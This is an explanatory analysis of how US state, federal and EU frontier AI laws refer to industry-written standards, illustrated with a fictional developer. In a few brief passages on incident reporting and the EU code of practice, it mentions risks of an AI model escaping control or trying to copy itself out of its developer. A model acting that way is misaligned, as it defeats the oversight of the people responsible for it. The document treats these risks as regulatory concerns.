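# Incorporating Industry-Written Standards by Reference into Frontier AI Statutes

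## How a law makes an outside standard binding

Incorporation by reference means that a law gives an outside document legal force by citing it instead of reproducing its text. Legislatures and agencies mostly use it for technical standards, such as those for wiring a house or managing the security of a company's network. Private or semi-public organizations write most of these standards, through committees that usually include the regulated companies, so when a law adopts one, people outside government have drafted part of the law.

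No known statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, orders companies to comply with a named industry standard. Most of these statutes refer to standards in weaker ways, and a few words in the reference determine how much authority a standards committee gains over what AI companies do.

### What a standard is and who writes it

A standard is an agreed way of doing something. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, separate technical standards from management standards. A technical standard might fix the shape of a connector, the format of a file or the procedure for a reliability test. A management standard describes the structures and processes by which an organization handles its risks and legal duties. The difference matters for regulation because an inspector can measure a connector, but with a management standard can mainly check that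 a process exists, and two companies with very different safety records can both have such a process.

Standards organizations range from industry consortia, made up mostly of companies, to bodies that also include academics and civil society groups. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone has more than 24,000 standards, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023). A single firm's product can also become a standard because it is widely used, as Nvidia's CUDA software did for training AI models, but a law can incorporate a standard by reference only if there is a document to cite.

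Procedures vary, but most standards bodies follow roughly the same steps. Somebody, often a company or a national member body, proposes a topic, and the members decide whether to take it on. A technical committee hands the drafting to a working group of experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. The group's text becomes a committee draft, and the committee works through its members' objections. The public can then comment on the draft, and the committee must consider the comments but need not accept them. The members then vote. If the draft passes, the body publishes it, often charging for copies. Every few years, a committee reviews the text and confirms, revises or withdraws it.

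Before a law cites it, an industry-written standard is voluntary. Companies adopt it because customers or insurers ask for it, or because it lets their products work with other companies' products. They show that they have adopted it through conformity assessment, which includes testing, inspection, auditing and certification. A law that cites the standard changes the consequences of ignoring it.

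### Static and dynamic reference

A static reference cites one dated edition. An invented example:

> A developer shall test each covered model in accordance with Model Testing Standard 100, 2026 edition.

A dynamic reference follows the standard wherever its authors take it:

> A developer shall test each covered model in accordance with Model Testing Standard 100, as amended.

Suppose the committee publishes a new edition in 2028 that drops one test and adds two. Under the static clause, developers must still run the 2026 tests, even if every engineer in the field considers them useless, until a legislature or agency changes the citation. Under the dynamic clause, their legal duty changes with the new edition without any decision by a public official, which in the United States raises a constitutional question about giving lawmaking power to private parties. Some drafters cite a standard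 without a date and leave the courts to work out which edition they meant.

### Five strengths of reference

The date determines which text applies. A separate choice determines what the company must do with that text, which can range from following it to little more than reporting.

A law can make an outside standard binding by requiring companies to comply with it. A company must then meet every requirement in the standard, and a regulator who wants to penalize it has to prove only that it departed from the text, not that the departure endangered anyone. This is incorporation by reference in the strict sense. Europe usually takes a different approach, but the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, noted in its highlights of a March hearing that a direct reference in EU law can make a normally voluntary standard mandatory.

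Under a presumption of conformity, the law states its own requirement in general terms, for instance that a system must be adequately robust, and treats a company that follows a recognized standard as having met it. A company may use another method, but it must then show with its own evidence that the method satisfies the law. If it follows the standard, the burden falls on the authorities to "disprove conformity", in the words of the European Commission, by proving that the product falls short of the law despite meeting the standard. This is much harder than proving that a company skipped a test.

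A safe harbor is voluntary and protects a company that follows a stated standard from some penalty or lawsuit, such as a negligence claim. The regulator or plaintiff then has to prove that the company did not follow the standard or that the claim falls outside the protection. Evidence that the product was dangerous may not be enough. A broadly drafted safe harbor can therefore protect companies more completely than a presumption does, even though it requires less of them. Some safe harbors, however, provide only a defense that an opponent can rebut.

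A weaker approach is to require a company to take a standard into account. The company must read the standard and consider it when designing its own measures, but it may then reject any or all of it. To establish a violation, a regulator has to prove that the company failed to consider the standard. If the company can produce a memo showing that it did, the regulator has little left to prove, unless the law also requires good reasons for the rejection.

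The weakest form requires a company only to describe how it uses standards, usually in a published document. The company chooses which standards to use and how closely to follow them, but it must describe those choices accurately. A regulator can act if the description is missing or false, but not because the company chose a poor standard or adopted little of it. The duty is stricter if another clause requires the company to do what its document promises. The regulator can then also act on a broken promise, although the company still decides what to promise.

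Either kind of citation can go with any of these strengths. "As amended" grants a lot of power when it follows "shall comply with" but very little when it follows "shall describe its use of". Commercial pressure also complicates the ranking, because many companies will treat a presumption as a command if the only alternative to a recognized standard is to build a legal case from scratch.

### The US federal rules

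The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* directs US federal agencies to carry out their policies using technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies. An agency may decline if using such a standard would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies. The Act's definition of technical standards includes "related management systems practices", so a document on how a company organizes its risk reviews can qualify, just as a test method can.

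OMB spells out the details in guidance to agencies, the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016). A voluntary consensus standard has to come from a process with five attributes:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, "with no single interest dominating the decision-making".
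- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts, and resolves conflicting views impartially.
- Appeals: participants can bring procedural complaints to an impartial process.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, which need not be unanimous, after considering comments and objections fairly.

All five concern procedure, and a committee can satisfy them and still produce a weak standard. The circular covers substance separately. Under it, agencies should consider how much protection a standard gives the public, what the alternatives would cost, and how far technology has moved since the last revision. They should prefer performance standards, which state a required result, over prescriptive ones, which state how to reach it. The circular also says that standards on measurement or testing, if primarily empirical,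 ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards resting on less objective factors. A document on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable would be very different from a measurement standard.

The duty to use consensus standards is weaker than the statute's "shall" suggests. Agencies need not use a standard when doing so would be "impractical," which OMB defines to include cases where the standard would fail to serve the agency's regulatory needs or would be less useful than another. Agencies also keep their authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, they may use one from outside the consensus process, write their own, or ask a standards organization to develop one.

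Federal law requires agencies to publish their regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it treats outside material as published there if the material is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the journal's director approves. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), cited as 1 CFR Part 51, sets the conditions for approval. The agency must give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, tell readers that the document is a requirement, and place a copy on file. Approval covers only that edition. To adopt a later one, the agency must publish a notice and amend its regulation, so Part 51 in effect limits agencies to static references. To keep incorporated standards from becoming outdated, OMB tells agencies to review them every three to five years, or sooner if, for example,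 technology has changed.

Part 51 never defines "reasonably available". Petitioners asked for a definition, as the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) recounts, but the revised rule only requires agencies to summarize the material and explain how the public can obtain it. Circular A-119 adds factors for agencies to weigh, including the price of a copy, whether the standards body will offer free read-only access during the comment period, and how much the public needs the text to scrutinize the agency's program. A standard can fail on one or more of these factors and still become law. OMB based the factors on a 2011 recommendation of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies administrative procedure.

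None of these rules binds a legislature. The circular expressly excludes the legislative branch, and Part 51 regulates what federal agencies submit to the Federal Register. Congress or a state legislature could therefore write "as amended" into a frontier AI statute without meeting the consensus tests or the availability test, subject to constitutional limits and, for a state, any rules of its own. If Congress instead told a federal agency to write the regulations, all three sets of rules would ordinarily apply.

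### The European method

Under European product law, by contrast, the legislature writes essential requirements into the law, stating what a product must achieve, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission sends a standardisation request, which identifies the legal requirements the standards should cover, to one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Their committees then draft the standards. For the EU AI Act, the request covers high-risk AI systems, and the drafting committee is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in 2021.

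Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft standards. After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission submits a reference to the standard for publication in the Official Journal of the European Union, along with an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. The presumption of conformity begins with that reference, and a standard without one has no special legal effect. The presumption does not extend to the AI Act's codes of practice, which help companies show compliance but have a weaker status.

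Under this arrangement, the public authority requests the standard at the start and checks it at the end, whereas a US agency mostly chooses among finished documents. The arrangement also gives harmonised standards an odd legal status, because companies may ignore them even though they become part of EU law once accepted, as the news service EUbusiness explains. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about this status among the problems that led the Commission to propose replacing the 2012 regulation behind the system.

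The Commission published that proposal in October 2026. It would set clearer deadlines, allow interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is being developed, and clarify when the Commission may fall back on "common specifications", technical rules it adopts itself. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

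### Why governments do this, and the worries

Governments use industry-written standards partly because the people who know how to test a new technology mostly work for the companies that build it. A standards committee lets the government use their knowledge without hiring them. Another reason is cost. Circular A-119 lists savings for the government, which does not have to develop its own standards, and a lighter compliance burden for companies.

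Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The agreement does not cover services, so it applies less clearly to an AI model that customers only reach online than to a physical product such as a toaster.

Mueller and Yoo make a general case for private AI standards on similar grounds. They call the approach "second-best", meaning that it is better than the realistic alternatives but not ideal. They argue in part that voluntary standards can compete, so companies can pick the ones that work. That advantage shrinks once a law selects one standard and requires everyone to follow it, so their case for standards is not automatically a case for incorporating them into law.

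They also concede much of what critics fear. They write that the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that diverge from the public's. Critics worry that this leads to capture, in which a rule-making process comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Critics also worry about obsolescence, because detailed specifications give clear guidance but become outdated quickly. This problem is acute for AI, where Narayanan and colleagues warn that a standard tied to one system architecture may not stay useful for long.

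Circularity is a less familiar problem. If a law requires companies to follow a standard, and the standard requires them to follow policies they write themselves, the law requires whatever each company has already decided to do. Management standards are especially prone to this. Even a sound, current and independent standard may raise legal doubts about whether a legislature may let a private committee change the law, and whether the public can be bound by a text it has to buy.

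## What frontier AI laws and bills say about standards

Larkfield is an imaginary AI developer. It earns $2 billion a year, has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years, and trained its latest model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose a consortium of AI companies publishes the fictional Model Testing Standard 100 and most of Larkfield's competitors adopt it, but Larkfield's engineers think the tests are poor and keep using their own. None of the laws and bills below names Standard 100, and few name any document, so Larkfield's risk depends on how each text refers to standards in general.

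### California, New York and Illinois

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the first US state law on frontier AI, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. Each must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

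The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute defines none of these terms, names no standard and gives no dates. This duty to describe is the weakest kind of reference in the order of strengths. A company that has read Standard 100 and rejected it still has an approach to incorporating standards that it can describe in a paragraph.

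The rest of the list would make it hard for a prosecutor to argue that "incorporating" presupposes that the company incorporates something. Another of the ten subjects, "using third parties" to assess risk, has the same grammatical form, yet a separate clause has the developer report only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which could be none. The California Legislature also wrote that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match best practices on disclosure.

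The words "comply with" have more force. A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Larkfield's position therefore depends on what it wrote:

- If its framework explains that it uses its own tests instead of Standard 100, it owes nothing for ignoring the standard.
- If the framework never mentions standards, the document is incomplete, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant one.
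- If the framework promises to run the Standard 100 tests and Larkfield skips them, the Attorney General has to prove only the promise and the departure. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception does not cover the duty to comply.

An industry standard can become binding in California only if a company promises to follow it. The company also decides whether its promise is static, covering one edition, or dynamic, covering later editions too. If Larkfield promises to follow Standard 100 "as amended" and dislikes a later edition, it can revise its framework to avoid following that edition, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification may embarrass Larkfield, but the statute sets no test for it to pass.

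Larkfield can describe its approach honestly and still face other claims. The duties in SB 53 add to those under other laws, so someone injured by the model could sue Larkfield for negligence and cite the standard it ignored as evidence of carelessness.

California comes closest to true incorporation in a clause about federal rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. California deems the developer in compliance with the incident-reporting section to the extent that it follows that document, and failing to follow it violates the California act.

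Developers can choose whether to opt in, but the arrangement binds those that do. It also covers guidance, which federal agencies can usually issue without the public comment process that regulations require, and which is normally not binding. If an agency issued guidance telling developers to classify incidents by an industry standard, a developer that had opted in would have to follow that standard or revoke its declaration. The clause applies only to incident reporting. No federal document can satisfy the duty to publish a framework, and no European document can satisfy that duty or the duty to report incidents.

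SB 53 also gives standards a role in deciding whom the law covers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", partly to reflect widely accepted national and international standards. The Legislature then decides whether to make the changes, so a standards committee cannot change these definitions by itself.

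New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text follows California's closely, but requires a developer to describe how it "handles" incorporating standards, rather than how it approaches doing so. This is a little firmer, because "handles" suggests that the developer does something, and a company can have an approach to something it never does. The developer's duty is still only to describe, so Larkfield would face no penalty in New York for openly rejecting Standard 100. If it broke its own framework, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

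Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026, shortly before two members of Congress released a first federal draft. SB 315 adds outside audits. An audit would make it easier to discover that Larkfield hadn't run the tests it promised, but it would not make Standard 100 binding if the auditor measured Larkfield against its own framework. Auditors also need methods of their own, and an industry that writes those methods gains some influence over what the audits find. The main federal bill of 2026 addresses this directly.

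### The July FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led that bill. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there, so it has no legal force. Its text combines four different uses of industry practice.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a clause on frameworks that resembles California's. It would require a large frontier developer to publish information on how it "carries out" the incorporation of "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". "Carries out" suggests more strongly than California's verb, "approaches", that the developer incorporates something, but the clause does not specify how much and omits the word "standards". A widely accepted practice could qualify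 even if it did not come from a standards body with balanced membership, published procedures or a right of appeal. The industry's handful of leading companies could largely create that acceptance by agreeing with one another.

A second clause could make the reference much stronger. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, and then review them every year. These regulations would go through the usual public notice and comment. The Under Secretary could try to use them to make Standard 100 mandatory. The federal rules on incorporation by reference would then apply, so the regulation would have to cite a dated edition.

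It is less clear whether the Under Secretary would have that much power. The regulations must "at a minimum" address each item that the bill requires in a framework, which suggests that they could go further. But the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow". A company fighting a mandatory test would argue that Congress had authorized rules on what a framework must contain, not on how to test a model. The government would answer that a framework is of little use without adequate tests.

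The bill's penalties also have a gap. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency section, counting each day as a separate violation. A different section grants the power to set minimum requirements, and the transparency section does not expressly require frameworks to meet them. If Larkfield's framework covered every subject on the statutory list but fell below a minimum in the regulations, the government would have to persuade a court to read the two sections together. If it succeeded, the fine for 30 days of violation could reach $30 million. SB 53 has no daily multiplier.

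The third use concerns auditors. Each year a large frontier developer would have to hire an independent third party to audit whether it follows its framework, "consistent with generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The reference is binding on the auditor because it is introduced by "shall". It is also dynamic in effect, because what auditors generally accept will change without a vote in Congress. It constrains Larkfield less, because the auditor would check whether Larkfield had substantially complied with its own framework. If Larkfield had rejected Standard 100 in that framework, ignoring the standard would not count as a deviation.

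The largest developers, including Larkfield, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. This requirement would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, as well as whether the company keeps its promises. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these assessors by "taking into account" relevant approaches and best practices, so here the government would have the duty to consider industry practice.

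An IVO could well conclude that Larkfield's tests are worse than those in Standard 100 and recommend that Larkfield adopt the standard's tests. Larkfield would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. The FRONTIER Act penalizes a company for failing to respond, but its text does not directly penalize an inadequate response. The Under Secretary's regulations might address this, since they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. The public would also see a redacted copy of the assessment, and a company may worry about that more than the fine.

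The fourth use is a safe harbor for assessors. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, but not from those alleging willful misconduct. Under the bill, an IVO has not committed willful misconduct if it acted consistently with its statutory duties and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations. Developers get no equivalent protection, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk even if its developer had complied with every published standard.

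The July bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. A single federal duty to describe would then replace the state duties, and a single federal official would decide whether to require anything stronger.

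### The newer federal proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had three other texts before it, all of which would leave stronger state laws in place. If any of them passed, California would still require Larkfield to publish its approach to standards, and New York would require the same from January 2027.

Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte is not formally attached to the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking. They describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Ignoring Standard 100 would therefore not in itself breach a federal safety standard. But the revision keeps relying on IVOs, so an assessor would still judge Larkfield's tests.

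Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under this licensing system, Larkfield would have to persuade the authorities before release that its model was fit to approve, and the government would not need to catch it breaking a rule. If reviewers were used to seeing Standard 100 results, submitting different ones could lead to delay or refusal. A standard can become nearly compulsory this way even if no statute cites it. How likely this is depends on the approval criteria and on the methods of the IVOs that the bill relies on for evaluations.

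The SAFE AI Act is further from becoming law. Its sponsors announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since issued a discussion draft. The bill departs most from leaving standards to industry. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government would set safety standards that models must meet. The draft gives some of this power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards office, which could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow.

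Under the SAFE AI Act, Larkfield would have to comply with Standard 100 only if the government adopted it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, that liability depends on what the model did, so Larkfield might not gain much by proving that it had followed the industry's tests. Most of the measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment.

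### Named frameworks in Colorado and Texas

Legislatures have written stronger references to standards into laws about AI in general. Colorado's 2024 AI act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. It required companies using these systems to run a risk management program that was reasonable given several factors. One factor was the latest version of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In place of that framework, the act accepted ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard from a private body, or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act.

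This was a fairly demanding duty to take a standard into account. A company that read ISO/IEC 42001 but did not follow it would have needed some other basis for calling its program reasonable. The act also gave a company an affirmative defense if it proved that it had discovered and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with one of the recognized frameworks.

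Colorado's original act therefore named an industry-written standard, unlike the frontier statutes. The state postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026, and lawmakers later removed both the duty and the defense. Under the original text, Larkfield's rejection of Standard 100 would hardly have mattered, because a company could choose among risk management frameworks and Standard 100 is a set of model tests, not a framework. Larkfield would have been exposed to liability if it had rejected all of the frameworks and used its own model to screen job applicants.

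Texas still has its version, in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The act, in force since January 1, 2026, mostly prohibits building or using AI for certain harmful purposes, for example with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A defendant avoids liability if it discovers the violation itself through one of several routes, including user feedback and red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Another route is internal review, which counts only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized risk management framework. The defense is therefore narrower than lawyers often suggest when they summarize it as protection for companies that follow NIST.

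The Texas defense is a safe harbor with a dynamic reference, because it cites the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. NIST can change the conditions of the defense by publishing a new edition. A private body whose framework is widely recognized can also change them, because the defense accepts such frameworks as an alternative. The consequences are modest, since a company can also qualify by finding the violation through testing, without using any framework. Larkfield would owe nothing in Texas for ignoring Standard 100. If it had built a system for a prohibited purpose, it could face a penalty of up to $200,000 for a violation it could not cure, and following Standard 100 would help only if Larkfield found the problem through the standard's tests.

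### The EU's presumption and its code of practice

The EU AI Act contains the strongest reference to standards of any frontier AI law now in force, but there is not yet a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 40, a provider whose model conformed to one would be presumed to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, to the extent that the standard covers them. The European Commission is not known to have requested a standard for these models. Larkfield would gain no presumption in Europe however closely it followed Standard 100, because a private consortium's document is not a harmonised standard.

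The Commission's own common specifications carry the same presumption under Article 41, and a provider that does not follow them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. But the Commission can adopt them only after it has requested a harmonised standard and the process has failed in one of the listed ways, for instance because the standards bodies refused the request or missed the deadline. Without a request for standards on general-purpose models, the Commission cannot adopt common specifications for those models.

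For now, the code of practice is the main way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Articles 53 and 55 allow them to rely on an approved code "until a harmonised standard is published". Independent experts drafted the code in a process that the Commission's AI Office organized, and the Commission judged it adequate in August 2025, just as the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

The code's legal effect is weaker than a presumption of compliance but stronger than a factor to consider. The Commission has agreed in advance to accept following the code as a suitable way to show compliance, and has said that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the code. However, the burden of proof does not formally shift, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has infringed the Act. Breaking the code is not itself an infringement, so the Commission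 has to show a breach of the Act's articles, though it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

A company that does not follow the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. This extra scrutiny gives the voluntary code some of the practical effect of a presumption of conformity.

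Larkfield faces more legal risk in Europe than in California, even though no one has adopted Standard 100 in Europe. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This duty is binding, but it doesn't specify a document or edition. The Commission could argue that Standard 100 is such a protocol because most of the industry uses it, and that tests known only to Larkfield are not standardised in any sense. Larkfield could reply that a poor test does not reflect the state of the art, however many companies run it. Both arguments are plausible, and the text does not settle whether "standardised" or "state of the art" prevails when the two conflict.

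The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, that is about $60 million. Signing the code would give Larkfield a recognized way to defend its own tests, if they met the code's commitments on evaluation, but only until a harmonised standard is published. After that, a company that wanted the safest position would have to follow the standard written by a committee, and Larkfield's engineers would have to decide again whether their own tests were worth defending.

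## What the AI standards contain and how reference can become circular

Developers in California must decide for themselves which documents count as national standards, international standards or industry-consensus best practices. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* suggests NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The obvious candidates for industry best practices are the technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. None of these documents specifies how dangerous a model must be before Larkfield has to withhold it.

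### What the documents contain

NIST published its framework in January 2023, after workshops and rounds of public comment. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers every kind of AI system, so the same text applies to a bank's loan model and a frontier model. An organization that follows it works out what could go wrong, chooses ways to measure the danger and decides what to do about it. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, so two developers could follow the framework faithfully and set very different limits.

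According to a comparison by the software vendor Rework, NIST's framework has no incident thresholds and does not cover cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. That is roughly accurate for the 2023 text but not for NIST's later work. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, which the Texas defense refers to, lists CBRN information among its risks. NIST has also circulated draft guidance on the misuse of highly capable models, which deals directly with catastrophic harm. Both documents recommend practices but let developers set the limits.

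CAISI, which is part of NIST, also tests models. In May 2026 it signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These agreements let a government office examine the models closely, but they are not a standard that a law could cite.

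ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 from a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, in which national standards bodies vote. It is a management standard, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. Anthropic lists its certificate in its *Voluntary commitments*. According to the company's account in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs to Achieve ISO 42001 Certification*, the certificate covers policies and processes, testing and monitoring, transparency toward users, and assigned responsibilities. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company tests its models and that someone is responsible for the results, but the standard does not specify what test result should stop a release.

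The Frontier Model Forum's reports are much closer to the subject of the frontier laws. A June 2025 report covers risk taxonomies and thresholds for frontier AI frameworks. But no known report commits the Forum's members to a common limit. Because the Forum represents developers, it would have trouble meeting OMB's balance requirement for consensus standards, though SB 53 doesn't apply that requirement to best practices.

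The documents with the broadest authorship cover catastrophe the least, with NIST's draft as a partial exception. The industry may also have reached less consensus than the statute's wording implies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* describes safety practices as still in their early stages, with developers researching which ones are best.

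### How the circle forms

A reference becomes circular when the document at the other end describes what the regulated companies already do. For frontier AI, this could happen in five steps:

1. Developers write their own safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September.
2. Somebody publishes what the policies have in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, and the Forum issues its technical reports.
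3. A legislature refers to best practice. The findings in SB 53, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance rules, reproduces, describe developers' voluntary frameworks as already "an industry best practice".
4. Developers cite the published practices in the frameworks that the law makes them write.
5. Auditors measure developers against the same practices.

This chain can form without anyone acting in bad faith. Each step is a sensible way to deal with a technology that outsiders understand poorly, and the third also has a political reason. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that approaches mirroring industry practice became law while stronger ones failed. Still, a company that passes the final audit has shown only that its practices resemble those of its competitors.

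The first three steps have happened, and the fourth has happened in part. The fifth has mostly yet to happen, since California's legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits before passing SB 53 (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). But companies are already preparing criteria that auditors might use. OpenAI announces in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for outside assessors. OpenAI also takes part in the ISO committee on AI and in a NIST-led consortium, and it helped found the Frontier Model Forum. One company therefore participates in nearly every stage of the circle, though this doesn't mean it controls them.

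A developer can shorten this process by using METR's (2025) free safety framework template, which has sample language based on the EU code of practice, METR's own survey of company policies and SB 53. METR warns that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, but a company could still fill it in and publish a framework drawn largely from its competitors' practices and the law's own headings.

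### Where outside content can enter

A regulator can break the circle by setting a minimum that companies did not choose. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a summary for the staff of AI companies, describes a few such minimums in the EU code of practice. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. They must protect their models against non-state outside attackers and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. They must also bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one, and the code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access. The code still lets signatories decide how much risk is acceptable.

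Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General make rules on the act's definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final text leaves any changes to the Legislature. Separately, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Accepting the EU code would have brought its minimum requirements into California, but accepting a federal agreement might have brought in none, because the developer and the agency can agree to whatever terms they like.

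An independent assessor can also add content if it uses its own criteria and someone must act on its findings. OpenAI's 2026 policy blueprint proposed a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that, under this plan, CAISI could not block a release and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the check would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Company-run arrangements raise doubts about independence. Under the April 2026 changes recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic selects the outside reviewers of its risk reports, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request a review and must approve the reviewers.

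The third entry point is a court, which in a negligence case can find that a whole industry's custom was careless.

### What three developers took from the standards

OpenAI, xAI and Google have all published frameworks since SB 53 passed, and these can be used as a rough test of whether reference is circular. If outside standards had much influence on the frameworks, at least one threshold or safeguard should be traceable to such a standard.

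OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its SB 53 document and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001, NIST's framework and frontier safety laws. The company also draws on METR's original proposal and unspecified industry best practices, and takes feedback from the Forum where appropriate. The framework sorts models into three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second CBRN tier when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI does not link any of these tiers to a clause in NIST's or ISO's documents.

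Law has influenced OpenAI more visibly than the standards have. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes figures for deaths and property damage that closely follow those in SB 53. Standards matter more in its security program, which it aligns with ISO 27001 and three related standards and supports with outside audits. These are general information security standards, so they can help prevent the theft of a model but do not address whether it is safe to release.

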